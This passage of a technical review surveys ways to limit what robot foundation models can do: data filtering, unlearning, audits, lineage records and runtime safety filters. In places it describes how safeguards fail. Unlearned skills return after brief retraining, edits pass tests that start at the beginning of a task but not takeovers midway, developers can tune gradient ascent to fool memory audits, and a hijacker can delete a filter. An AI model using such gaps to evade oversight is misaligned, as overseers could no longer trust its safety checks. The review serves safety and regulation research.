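*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports tests of three robots (the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and the humanoid Apollo) on tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. Models trained on a single robot's data did poorly. Models trained on data from all three, with a method for aligning the robots' movements, did significantly better and finished some of the tasks completely. The humanoid, which had the least data of its own, gained most from the other robots' data. A ban on sharing data between robots would therefore probably hurt makers of new robots more than established makers.

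In Ai and colleagues' version, π0.7 folded shirts with two heavy industrial arms for which the team had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had folded shirts with the smaller robot but never with these arms, made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. The robot was clearly competent, although with only thirty attempts, the operators' true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

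π0.7 also changed its technique. Operators of the smaller robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. With the industrial arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the arms' shape better. An inspector who searched the recordings for a particular dangerous movement might therefore not find it, yet the robot could still work out its own version.

Some designs depend even less on the robot's body. *PointPilot* (2026) predicts how the object should move, then uses geometry to calculate the arm's movements. After training on ALOHA, the policy also controlled two robots for which it had no demonstrations, ARX and Piper. In tests with 100 attempts per task, it shook a bottle successfully in 100% of attempts on ALOHA, 93% on ARX and 75% on Piper. A conventional VLA succeeded in 100%, 90% and 41%, respectively.

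Where transfer fails, a small amount of new data often makes up for it. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), success on two robots absent from the original training rose with the hours of data per task, from 6.7% to 53.3% on one and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the other. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the usual requirement is a few hours and fewer than 200 examples. A customer could collect that in a day, so withholding a robot's data from the original training would only briefly keep that robot from learning a skill.

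In all of these experiments, the training data still included another robot doing the task, so none of them tested what happens when a developer withholds a skill from every source.

### New tasks from leftover parts

Physical Intelligence's extensive search for the origin of π0.7's air fryer skill, which the company had not deliberately taught, comes closest to an answer. Ai and colleagues found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in someone's home and some related material in DROID, a public robot dataset. They suspect that web data contributed too. When they told the robot to load a sweet potato without coaching it aloud through the steps, it completed only part of the task, after a few false starts.

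To keep air fryers out of the training data, a developer would have had to find those two recordings, and the web data would still have included descriptions of air fryers. Nobody removed the recordings and retrained the model, so it is unknown whether the skill would have survived. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on every new task tested. Broad removal therefore seems to work but takes away a lot of useful ability, while narrow removal takes away little but probably leaves some of the unwanted skill in place.

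New combinations may be easier for these models than new movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page lists average progress scores of 0.83 on familiar tasks, 0.70 on new tasks in new settings, and 0.54 on tests that required adapting movements or inventing new ones. The scores give partial credit and the tests differ, so the comparison is rough. If the pattern holds, a rule that removed dangerous movements from training data would be easier to make effective than one that removed dangerous combinations, but it would not stop a robot from using a harmless movement, such as pouring, in a dangerous combination.

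Only one of these tests comes close to misuse. π0.7's training data showed robots clearing tables by putting dishes in a bin for washing and rubbish in the trash. Ai and colleagues asked the robot to do the reverse, putting the dishes in the trash and the rubbish in the bin. Earlier models tended to ignore such instructions and repeat the sorting in their training data, but π0.7 followed them much more often. Putting dishes in the trash does little harm, but the earlier models' tendency to ignore unusual requests was an accidental safeguard, and better instruction-following weakens it.

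Some of the combining happens outside the trained policy. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) describes a planner that breaks a goal into steps, sends them to a frozen policy, checks the camera images and retries after failures. On real-world tasks that the policy had failed for lack of reasoning, success rose from near zero to over 90%, with no new data or training. No limit on the training mixture would have prevented this, so a regulator would have to restrict the planner or the instructions it may send to the robot.

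Movement data still matters. Kshitiz and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, control a robot directly. The model used a correct method for taking apart a LEGO structure, holding the structure with one arm and pulling off a brick with the other, but the robot took 88 minutes to dismantle and sort just one. General knowledge was a poor substitute for practised movement, so withholding the movement data for an unusual physical skill might slow an attacker down considerably. Withholding data would do little about common skills such as pouring, which any useful kitchen robot has to learn.

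### Keeping a policy near its data

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and limit how far the policy departs from it. In offline reinforcement learning, this limit has an ordinary engineering purpose. The algorithm may badly overestimate the value of an action missing from the data, such as throwing the cup at the shelf, and it cannot correct the estimate by trying the action.

A support constraint allows an action only if it was likely enough in the recorded behaviour $\beta$:

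$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad \beta(a \mid s) \ge \varepsilon$$

This constraint rules out throwing the cup but allows going from A to C, because carrying the cup to the counter is a familiar action at the table, and carrying it to the shelf is a familiar action at the counter. The constraint applies to each step separately, so the robot can take the whole route even if nobody recorded it.

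Checking one step at a time has another weakness, which *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) illustrates with a drone flying towards a tree. The next metre is clear, so a one-step check lets the drone continue until it has no room to turn. Similarly, a familiar action can lead to a state where everything the robot could do next is unfamiliar.

Lyapunov density models look further ahead. Let $P(s,a)$ be how common a state and action are in the training data. Rewritten in terms of $P$, the model computes

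$$g(s,a) = \min\Big\{P(s,a),\ \max_{a'} g(s',a')\Big\}$$

by starting with $g = P$ and updating until the values settle. The result is the highest level of familiarity that the robot can maintain from then on. The controller accepts an action only if $g$ is above a chosen cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.05. One action has a density of 0.30 but leads to a state where the best available value is 0.01. Another has a density of 0.10 and leads to a state where the best available value is 0.08. A one-step check would accept both. The Lyapunov density model assigns them values of 0.01 and 0.08, so it rejects the first and accepts the second.

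Kang tested this on a simulated hopping robot. The robot fell over when the cutoff was too loose, stood still when it was too strict, and hopped to its target at cutoffs in between. Learned versions of the model also outperformed one-step density checks in several other simulations. The guarantee covers only whether the robot stays near its training data, and it weakens as errors in the learned model grow.

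That guarantee is of little use in the kitchen. Suppose the training data contains many recordings of a robot cleaning a sink with bleach and many others of it using ammonia. Pouring the bleach has a density of 0.10. The camera then shows a wet sink, much like those in the ammonia recordings, and pouring ammonia there has a density of 0.08. Both densities are above the cutoff, and every predicted image and movement resembles the training data. The Lyapunov density model therefore allows the robot to mix the two chemicals, which produces chloramine gas.

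If the robot's record of its state included what was already in the sink, pouring ammonia onto bleach would have a density near zero, and either method would block it. Both methods would also block pouring leftover juice onto dish soap if nobody had recorded that, because density measures how common something is in the data, and many harmless things are rare. A cutoff strict enough to stop every unrecorded mixture would also stop much of the new behaviour that people buy a general robot for.

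Sinha and colleagues recommend recording accidents so that robots can learn from them, but this could make the problem worse, because each recording of the dangerous mixture raises its density in the training data. Labels like π0.7's might help, since its operators always ask for top quality and no mistakes. But those labels mark errors such as a missed grasp or the wrong subtask, so an annotator might well give a robot a 5 for quality after watching it pour ammonia neatly into a wet sink.

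## Experiments on removing data and skills from trained robots

A developer may want to remove the influence of a particular recording from a robot, or may discover a dangerous habit only after training. Filtering removes data before training. Once the model is trained, the developer can retrain it without the data or use unlearning, which edits the existing model until the unwanted influence or skill seems to be gone. Unlearning can take minutes.

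Filtering and retraining are meant to ensure that certain recordings had no influence on the model, but the robot may still learn the skill in those recordings from other data. Unlearning methods are mostly meant to stop the robot from doing something, whether or not the model still carries traces of the recordings. Someone worried about accidents will care most about the behaviour, but a person who has withdrawn consent to the use of their data may care more about the traces.

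### Editing a model to forget

*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, April 2026) describes a way to edit OpenVLA-7B, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters. Its opening example is a robot that picks up the red cup when asked for the blue one. The fault could lie in the part of the model that processes images, the language model that outputs the actions, or the "projector" that connects them, so the method edits all three.

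The developer first sorts examples into three sets. The forget set contains behaviour to remove, the retain set contains behaviour to keep, and the boundary set contains behaviour that resembles the forget set but that the robot must keep. For the kitchen robot, pouring ammonia into a sink that contains bleach would go in the forget set, pouring juice into a glass in the retain set, and pouring ammonia into a clean, wet sink in the boundary set. The two sinks might look the same on camera, in which case no edit could remove one behaviour and keep the other.

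Next, the method picks the layers to edit. For each layer $l$ it computes two gradients, which show how changes to that layer's parameters $\theta_l$ would affect the model's errors on the forget set ($g^f$) and on the retain set ($g^r$). Layers in the image encoder and the projector get the score

$$\phi(l) = \frac{\|g^f_l\|}{\|\theta_l\| + \varepsilon}\,\big(1-\cos(g^f_l, g^r_l)\big)^{\alpha}$$

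where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and $\alpha$ was 1 in the experiments. If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, the bracket is 0.1 and the layer scores badly, because damaging the unwanted behaviour there would damage the rest too. If the gradients are unrelated, the bracket is 1. Layers in the language model get a simpler score, the size of $g^f$ divided by the size of $g^r$. The method starts with the few highest-scoring layers and adds more from the language model if the robot hasn't forgotten enough.

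Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_{\text{feat}} L_{\text{feat}} - \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} - \lambda_m L_{\text{mismatch}}$$

- $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the error on the retain set, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model there.
- $L_{\text{feat}}$ measures how much the model's internal picture of the scene has changed on the retain and boundary sets.
- $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the error on the forget set. The minus sign means that training makes it larger.
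- $L_{\text{mismatch}}$ measures how far the new outputs on the forget set are from the old ones, and training makes this larger as well.

The $\lambda$s set the weight of each term. The method edits the image encoder first, then the projector, then the language model. It stores all changes in small add-on matrices called adapters, which a developer can remove if the edit goes wrong. Anyone else with access to the files could remove them too, unless the developer merges them into the model and keeps the original private.

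On real-robot data from Open X-Embodiment, the edited model had a task success rate of 78% and broke the safety rule in 5% of probes. Plain gradient ascent, which only increases the error on the forget set, also reduced violations to 5%, but task success was 40%. NPO, the best of the other methods, had 74% task success and 8% violations. Editing only the projector and the language model gave 77% task success and 6% violations, and the difference from editing everything is within the usual variation between runs.

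These scores lack two important comparisons, with the unedited model and with a model retrained without the forget set. Accuracy on the actions the robot was supposed to keep also fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was the smallest drop of any method tested, but still substantial.

Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can bring back some of the removed behaviour. When Ranjan and Polyzou stored each parameter in 4 bits, violations rose from 5% to 8% for their method and from 5% to 16% for gradient ascent. A cap on onboard computing would encourage this compression, so a regulator who also required unlearning would need to test the compressed model. Ranjan and Polyzou say their method does not provide certified erasure, and they warn that repeated unlearning requests could gradually degrade the robot.

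### Taking over a task already under way

Most tests of unlearning start the robot at the beginning of the prohibited task, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started it partway through in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*. They let the original policy begin a task in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and then handed control to an edited policy. They did this either ten control steps after the first command to close the gripper or halfway between that point and the end of the task.

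The table gives averages over three groups of tasks. "Incidents" are events such as dropping the held object or making something else fall.

| Policy | Prohibited task, from the start | Prohibited task, after takeover | Incidents after takeover | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
| RMU (scrambles internal signals) | 39.9% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 97.5% |
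| NPO with retained tasks | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| VLA-Forget, adapted | 0.4% | 30.9% | 20.3% | 72.9% |
| Refusal training | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| SAFI | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 94.6% |

An inspector who tested the adapted VLA-Forget only from the start of the task would have concluded that it had almost entirely removed the task. The original method might do better than the 30.9% suggests, because Liu and colleagues had to rebuild it for a version of OpenVLA with a different action format, and their version's outputs changed when they saved and reloaded it. But NPO shows the same gap between starting the task and taking it over, so the problem isn't limited to one implementation.

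A robot that fails to finish a task can still be unsafe. Refusal training teaches the robot to return its arm to a home position. When the refusal-trained model took over midway through placing a wine bottle on a rack, it never completed the placement but caused an incident in 65% of episodes. It also turned on a prohibited stove in nearly every takeover.

SAFI (State-Aware Fallback Imitation), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, teaches the robot what to do instead. It takes demonstrations of the prohibited task, keeps the images and the instruction, and replaces the recorded movements with a command to hold still. The arm gets zero movement, and the gripper keeps doing whatever it was doing at that moment. Training then minimises

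$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,|\hat a - a_{\text{hold}}|}_{\text{prohibited task}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,|\hat a - a_{\text{recorded}}|}_{\text{tasks to keep}}$$

where $\hat a$ is the action that the policy predicts. This takes 300 updates, or about 12 minutes on one high-end graphics chip shared between two such runs.

Both terms are necessary. Without the first, the robot completed the prohibited task after at least 99.7% of takeovers, and without the second, it lost every other skill.

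A further test probably explains why the other methods fail. Liu and colleagues trained one version of SAFI only on moments before the gripper first closes. It refused the task from the start, but after takeover it completed the task in 100% of episodes in one group and 98.7% in another. When they spread the same number of training examples over the whole task, completion after takeover was 0.6% in both groups. If an edited policy stops at the first step, nobody sees that it can still perform the later ones. In a home, a robot could reach those later steps if a person began the job by hand or a new instruction came halfway through.

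SAFI needs demonstrations of a prohibited task in order to suppress it, which creates a problem for rules that require developers to delete dangerous recordings. It also cut the success rate of a planted backdoor attack from 87.5% to zero, but the training used demonstrations of the attack, which developers can't collect if they don't know about the backdoor.

Before using SAFI, the team checks that a simple scripted hold would stop the task without an accident. The kitchen robot could fail this check, because an arm that freezes while tipping a bottle keeps pouring. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may need a controlled movement, such as putting the object down.

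All the tests took place in simulation, with one type of VLA and a single training run per edit. With no incidents in at most 880 takeovers, the true rate could still be about one in 300. Holding also became less reliable over time. On one task involving a bowl between a plate and a small dish, the robot had completed the prohibited placement in 27.5% of episodes after 220 steps and 37.5% after 440.

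Sometimes a robot can do a task in a better way instead of stopping. *Behavior Uncloning (2026)* gives the example of a robot that has learned from mixed demonstrations to hand over a knife blade-first. Its method briefly retrains the policy towards the desired way of doing the task, using a temporary classifier to distinguish it from the unwanted way. Across eight simulated and real tasks, this raised success by 44 percentage points and came close to the results of retraining on filtered data.

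Other faults don't correspond to a particular set of recordings. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robots that close the gripper on empty air and then carry on as if they had picked something up. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate patterns, to find patterns that appear during these failures, and then trained the model to suppress them. The error rate fell by 21.7 percentage points and the task success rate rose by 22.1 points. However, the edited robots succeeded in only 89% of the cases that the originals had handled, so a robot that improved overall could lose the ability to do a particular job.

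### Damage to other skills, and skills that return

The cheapest edit is a subtraction. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, trained a specialist model for each of ten simulated skills. The difference between a specialist's parameters and those of the common starting model is the skill's "task vector" $\tau$. They then subtracted it from a model that could do all ten:

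$$\theta_{\text{edited}} = \theta - \alpha\tau$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the subtraction suppressed the target skill and left the other nine partly working in five of ten cases. In three cases it failed to suppress the target, and in two the robot lost all its skills. The team then tuned $\alpha$ for the five successful cases and tested the robot from new starting positions. The robot never completed the target task, but it kept on average only 52% of its performance on the other nine, and in one case only 4%.

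For one skill, opening a drawer, they compared several methods from the same starting positions.

| Method | Opening the drawer | Nine other tasks, average | Worst of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20 of 20 | 93.3% | 85% |
| Subtraction | 0 of 20 | 73.9% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent plus training on kept tasks | 0 of 20 | 88.3% | 35% |
| Retraining without the drawer task | 0 of 20 | 95.6% | 85% |

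Retraining was clearly the best method. It was also a small test of leaving a skill out of all the robot demonstrations in a training set, and in this case the skill did not reappear. But this set had ten clearly labelled tasks, whereas a large robot dataset has no label that reliably identifies every demonstration involving a drawer.

A regulator would probably want to prohibit more than one skill. Success on the skills meant to be kept fell to 10% when two skills were subtracted at once, and subtracting three or more destroyed the whole policy. More sophisticated ways of combining the subtractions didn't solve this.

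The suppressed skill was also easy to restore. After 250 steps of training on the drawer task, the edited model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never seen the task still failed all 20. Wang and colleagues conclude that the edit probably masks the skill instead of erasing it, although they tested only one skill in one training run. Masking may be enough to prevent an accident, since an ordinary owner won't retrain the robot, but it offers little protection against someone who has the model's files and a few hours to retrain it.

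If editing a trained model only masks a skill, filtering the data before training should be harder to reverse, because the model would have no hidden skill to recover. No experiment here tests this on a robot foundation model. The nearest evidence comes from language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering their pretraining data builds in safeguards that resist tampering, even in models whose parameters anyone can download.

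Robots probably would not benefit as much. Text on a dangerous technical subject tends to use distinctive words that a filter can look for, but a recording of a robot pouring bleach contains much the same joint movements as one of it pouring water. Filtering out text that mentions bleach is more feasible, but the company that trains the underlying vision-language model would have to do it, and the robot would lose knowledge it needs to avoid accidents.

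Data removed by a filter may be easier to replace for a robot than for a language model. To teach a language model a rare technical subject, an attacker must find good documents about it, whereas a robot can be taught a movement by demonstration, and a day of recording may be enough. Filtering would therefore protect better against attackers who can only give the robot instructions than against those who can retrain it.

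### When behaviour and memory disagree

People who ask a company to delete their recordings want to know whether it has. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ways to check this in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. They collected 130 demonstrations of a robot arm moving a cup, 30 of which taught it to let go in the wrong place and knock the cup over. They trained a policy on all 130, edited it to remove the influence of the 30, and compared it with policies retrained on the other 100.

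The behaviour audit tests whether the edited robot acts like a retrained one. The memory audit uses a membership inference attack, which predicts from the model's errors whether a recording was in its training data. A score of 1 means that the attack always ranks the training recordings as more likely to be training data than the others, and random guessing would score 0.5. The retrained policies scored 0.639 on average, a little above 0.5 because the test used only 40 recordings.

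| Policy | Successes on the real robot | Memory score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 | 5 of 20 | 1.000 |
| Same, with extra training on the good 100 | 9 of 20 | 1.000 |
| Same, redirected towards correct actions | 18 of 20 | 1.000 |
| Retrained on the good 100 | 20 of 20 | 0.639 |

The redirected policy, which uses the same general approach as *Behavior Uncloning*, performed the task nearly as well as the retrained one. But the attack could identify the 30 recordings as easily as before. The edit had changed the model's response only around the moment where the bad demonstrations went wrong, which made up less than a tenth of their frames, and the model retained information from the rest.

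With gradient ascent, the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. After 200 steps the memory score was 0.650, almost the same as for a retrained policy, but the robot's actions were further from the retrained robot's than before the edit. With more steps, the model became worse at predicting the 30 recordings than a model that had never seen them, which is itself a sign of tampering. On two other policies trained by the same recipe, the full procedure left the memory score at 0.913 and 0.863, so a developer could not rely on it even to match a retrained policy's memory score.

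Li and colleagues then combined the audits and compared each edited policy of this type with 19 independently retrained ones. Every edited policy was less typical than all 19, the strongest rejection possible with 19 comparisons ($p = 1/20$). The test can show that a deletion failed but can't prove that one succeeded, because a different attack might reveal something this one missed.

The evidence comes from one cup-moving task, and the team tested the policies one after another, so changes in the equipment could have affected the comparison. However, the same mismatch appeared with π0.5, a much larger model. Extra training on good data raised its success from 2 to 18 out of 20 but left the memory score at 1.000.

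The audit a regulator needs depends on the purpose of the rule. The redirected policy is a good repair if the aim is to stop cups from falling, and it takes a fraction of the resources needed for retraining, but it does not satisfy a rule that gives people a right to have their data removed. Even an audit of behaviour depends on which positions are tested. The unedited π0.5 robot failed at 18 of the 20 cup positions, but an inspector who tried only the other two would have approved it.

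### Robots that learn from several people

Retraining without some of the data is well defined for a frozen model, because the developer has a fixed dataset and can leave part of it out. It is less clear for a robot that learns online, because later corrections depend on what the robot has already learned. If one person teaches a household robot to go around the left side of the table, everyone who corrects it later is correcting a robot that already goes left. Deleting the first person's corrections leaves those later ones in place.

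In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested methods for removing what a robot had learned from one user. They used two simulated robots and scripted users, which let them rerun the simulation without that user. They then compared the robot each method produced with the robot from the rerun.

When users took full control to correct the robot, removal worked if the developer had kept a log and could repeat the remaining training sessions in their original order. This gave a robot as close to the goal as random variation in training allows. Mixing all the remaining corrections together and retraining once did not get as close, because the last sessions affect the robot most and mixing loses their order.

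Nudges were harder to remove. If a user moves the robot's action a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what they want, the robot records

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\, a_{\text{user}}$$

When $\alpha = 0.3$, 70% of the recorded correction is the robot's own action, which the removed person helped to shape. For intermediate values of $\alpha$, none of the methods Pathak and Krishna tested recovered the right robot. Even rebuilding the corrections from each user's true preferences solved only part of the problem, because the removed person had also changed the situations in which the other users made their corrections.

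A company might stop accepting a harmful user's corrections and rely on everyone else's to undo their effect. How well this works depends on the replay buffer, the store of old corrections the robot reuses in later training so it doesn't forget them. In one test, a harmful user had taught the robot to prefer one of two gaps in a wall, and the remaining users all preferred the other. At first the robot used the harmful user's gap 66 percentage points more often than it would have without that person. After eight more rounds of training, the excess was still 10 points. When the researchers also deleted the harmful user's corrections from the buffer, it fell to 1 point.

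Logs were less useful for assigning blame. When one of three users was clearly harmful, that user could be identified from the log in 85–95% of runs. When six users had random preferences, replaying the log without each user in turn ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections. The log is also a privacy risk because it contains everything the removed person did. Pathak and Krishna advise deleting that person's entries once the removal is complete.

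These networks were small and had only a few inputs, but the difficulty with nudges comes from how people correct the robot, so it would probably apply to larger models too. Regulators therefore have a reason, unrelated to accidents, to favour frozen models. A rule that allowed online learning could require developers to store the order and random seeds of all updates, and to keep each user's corrections separate in the buffer.

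### Checking what a robot learned from

Enforcing a rule on training data depends on reliable records of that data. *RoboLineage (2026)* is an open-source system that keeps such records for robot policies. It links each recording to the review that accepted or rejected it, each accepted recording to a dataset, and each dataset to the model version it trained. The system locks the dataset before training starts. It also gives files a content hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, which would change if the file were altered.

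With these records, an inspector could trace the version on a robot to its locked dataset and check that dataset for prohibited recordings. If a recording later turned out to be dangerous, the company could find every model trained on it.

AI agents do much of the reviewing, and *RoboLineage* reports a test of them on 500 recorded attempts at 25 tasks. The full system admitted four of the 194 recordings that experts had rejected for training (2.1%), while a vision-language model that only watched the videos admitted 16%. Even four recordings could matter, because the search for the source of π0.7's air fryer skill found only two that showed a robot using one. The reviewers also judged mainly whether an attempt succeeded and would be useful for training, so a safety rule would need its own criteria.

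A more basic limitation of lineage records is that the developer keeps them. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but the developer could also have trained on files it didn't record. The records also begin with the robot data, so they don't cover the data used to train the underlying vision-language model.

Rerunning the training would be the most direct check. Pathak and Krishna could reproduce their deployed policy exactly from its log, but their networks were tiny. Retraining a large vision-language-action model would take a lot of compute, and small differences in hardware or software could change the result.

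The memory audit that Li and colleagues used can catch a false record with fewer resources. If a company's records exclude 30 recordings, but an attack detects them far more easily in the company's model than in models trained without them, the records are probably wrong. The inspector would need copies of the recordings, access to the model's errors and some honestly trained models for comparison. Failing to detect the recordings would be much weaker evidence that the records are right, since the company could have run gradient ascent until the score looked right.

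## Experiments that limit a robot's actions instead of its learning

The main alternative to restricting what a robot learns is to leave its training alone and put a safety filter between the learned controller and the motors. If the filter works, it works regardless of what the controller learned, so nobody has to search the training data or prove anything about a model with billions of parameters. An inspector can concentrate on the filter, its sensors and the brakes.

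### Braking in time

A robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second, and its brakes can take off 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.25 \text{ metres}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the braking rate. If the filter waits until the wall is 20 cm away, the robot hits it at about 0.45 metres per second. The filter therefore has to act before the gap shrinks to 25 cm, and earlier still if there is a delay, since a tenth of a second adds another 10 cm. At twice the speed, the stopping distance is a full metre.

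A crude filter would do nothing until the last moment and then brake as hard as possible. A control barrier function allows something gentler. It is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is zero or more whenever the state is safe. With a gap of $d$ metres, one choice is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{4}$$

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The filter then requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

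for some positive number $\alpha$. The robot may use up its margin quickly while the margin is large, but only slowly once it is small. If $h$ starts above zero, it can shrink towards zero but never drop below it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves that a system obeying a condition of this kind stays inside its safe set.

Many commands may satisfy the inequality. In the standard version, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller asked for. For the robot at 1 metre per second, with $\alpha = 2$, the inequality limits the acceleration to $4h - 2$:

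| Gap to the wall | Margin $h$ | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.75 m | speeding up by at most 1 m/s² |
| 0.75 m | 0.5 m | holding speed or braking |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m | braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 0.25 m | 0 | full braking |

The gap alone would be a poor choice for $h$. Its rate of change is $-v$, which braking cannot change instantly, so the filter could not satisfy the inequality by adjusting the command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the rate of change of $h$ has to depend directly on the command, and describes extensions for cases where it doesn't.

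The guarantee also depends on the brakes working as well as the filter assumes. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot needs 50 cm to stop, and a filter that assumes 25 cm will let it crash. Small disturbances matter less. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat enlarged version of the safe set, so a designer can add a margin.

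Sometimes no safe command exists. If a child steps out 20 cm in front of the robot, satisfying the inequality would take more braking than the robot has. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check in advance, for certain simple systems, where safety and the motors' limits will conflict. This helps with fixed obstacles such as walls, but it can't prevent a child from running into the robot's path.

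### A filter for robot foundation models

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, put a filter called ATACOM behind existing robot models. It computes

$$a_{\text{out}} = B(s)\,a_{\text{model}} + c(s) + r(s)$$

where $a_{\text{out}}$ is the action the robot carries out, $s$ is its state and $a_{\text{model}}$ is the action the model proposes. The matrix $B(s)$ bends that action so that it runs along the edge of the permitted region instead of across it. If the model orders the gripper diagonally down into a table, the sideways part of the movement can continue while the downward part fades out. The term $c(s)$ compensates for motion that would happen anyway, and $r(s)$ pushes the robot back if something has knocked it outside the region.

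In the main test, a real arm run by π0, an earlier relative of π0.7, had to pick up fruit and balls and put them in a box. Without the filter, the arm frequently hit the table on the easiest task and often knocked over obstacles on the other two. The filter prevented both. On average, it hardly changed the success rate, which rose on the easiest task, because the gripper no longer lost its alignment by hitting the table, and fell on the hardest, which had up to three obstacles. The average time rose from 23 to 25 seconds. Picking up a ball about 10 cm from a large cardboard box took 30 seconds instead of 23.

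The team had fine-tuned π0 on about 300 demonstrations, all safe, but the robot still crashed without the filter. In simulated air hockey, a model called OCTO learned from 500 safe demonstrations and kept breaking its limits throughout training. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found that the unfiltered model's violations grew with more training in tests on a physical robot. A rule that allowed only safe demonstrations would have achieved much less here than the filter did.

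Filters can also react faster than large models. π0 produced 15 actions a second, while ATACOM recalculated its correction 60 times a second. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 6.7 cm between the model's actions and 1.7 cm between corrections.

The method assumes that developers know how commands change the robot's state, which they usually do, and that they can write each safety condition as a smooth formula. For the arm, the formulas kept spheres covering the robot away from boxes around the obstacles. The researchers drew those boxes themselves, using images from several depth cameras. The guarantee applies only to the boxes, so it would not cover a cat that jumped onto the table until something detected the cat and a box was added. Tölle and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can specify every constraint in advance for open-ended tasks.

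An attacker who can replace a robot's controller could probably also delete a filter stored on the same computer. Protecting against the hijackers RAND worries about would therefore require running the filter on separate hardware that ordinary updates cannot change.

### Constraints written in ordinary language

A household might want to tell its robot to avoid the wine bottle without hiring someone to write a formula. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that takes such an instruction along with the camera images. It estimates

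$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}$$

where $h$ is the distance to the forbidden object beyond a minimum gap and $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. This is the same calculation as in the Lyapunov density model, with distance in place of familiarity. A robot 20 cm from a wall at 1 metre per second has a positive $h$ but a negative $V$, because every available action ends in a collision.

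When the learned filter classifies an action as unsafe, it samples alternatives and picks the nearest one that it classifies as safe. The team tested this in simulation on 50 scenes per task, with a basic controller that ignored the instruction.

| Filter | Collisions while moving a block | Block delivered | Collisions while wiping | Dirt wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
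| One filter for all objects, exact positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| One filter for all objects, cameras | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |
| One filter per object, exact positions | 48% | 62% | 18% | 15% |
| One filter per object, cameras | 56% | 54% | 58% | 6% |

With cameras, the general filter did terribly at the wiping task, preventing only about one collision in seven while blocking nearly all of the cleaning. It did better at stacking three blocks in a stated order, which the basic controller always got wrong because the researchers had placed the wrong block closest to the gripper. With the filter and cameras, the robot took the blocks in the right order in 80% of scenes and finished the stack in 52%, but it never finished a stack of four blocks.

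The filter partly transferred to new objects. In a separate block-moving test, where the controller headed straight for the forbidden object, the collision rate was 26% with familiar objects and 52% with new ones. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter provides no guarantees.

The researchers had to use distances from the simulator to define failure during training, because vision-language models were too unreliable as judges. The best of the eleven they tried, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of failures from a single observation, and several classified almost every scene as safe. The newest models might do better. But a learned filter is itself a neural network, so people would still need to find out what it has learned and how to check it, which filters were supposed to make unnecessary. ATACOM was so reliable in its tests largely because people gave it the formula and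 the boxes.

### Predicting what a movement will do

A robot arm that avoids obstacles can still squeeze something too hard or push one object into another. Predicting these accidents takes a world model, a program that forecasts how an action will change a scene. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested how accurate such a model must be, starting with a perfect one.

The robots worked in simulation, so the filter could copy the simulator's exact state and simulate the next half second of movement. It checked for four violations: moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm, pressing with more than 200 newtons, hitting the robot's own arm, or tilting a carried object too far. If it found any, it simulated 15 other movements from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 were unsafe, it also tried lifting the arm by about 2 cm.

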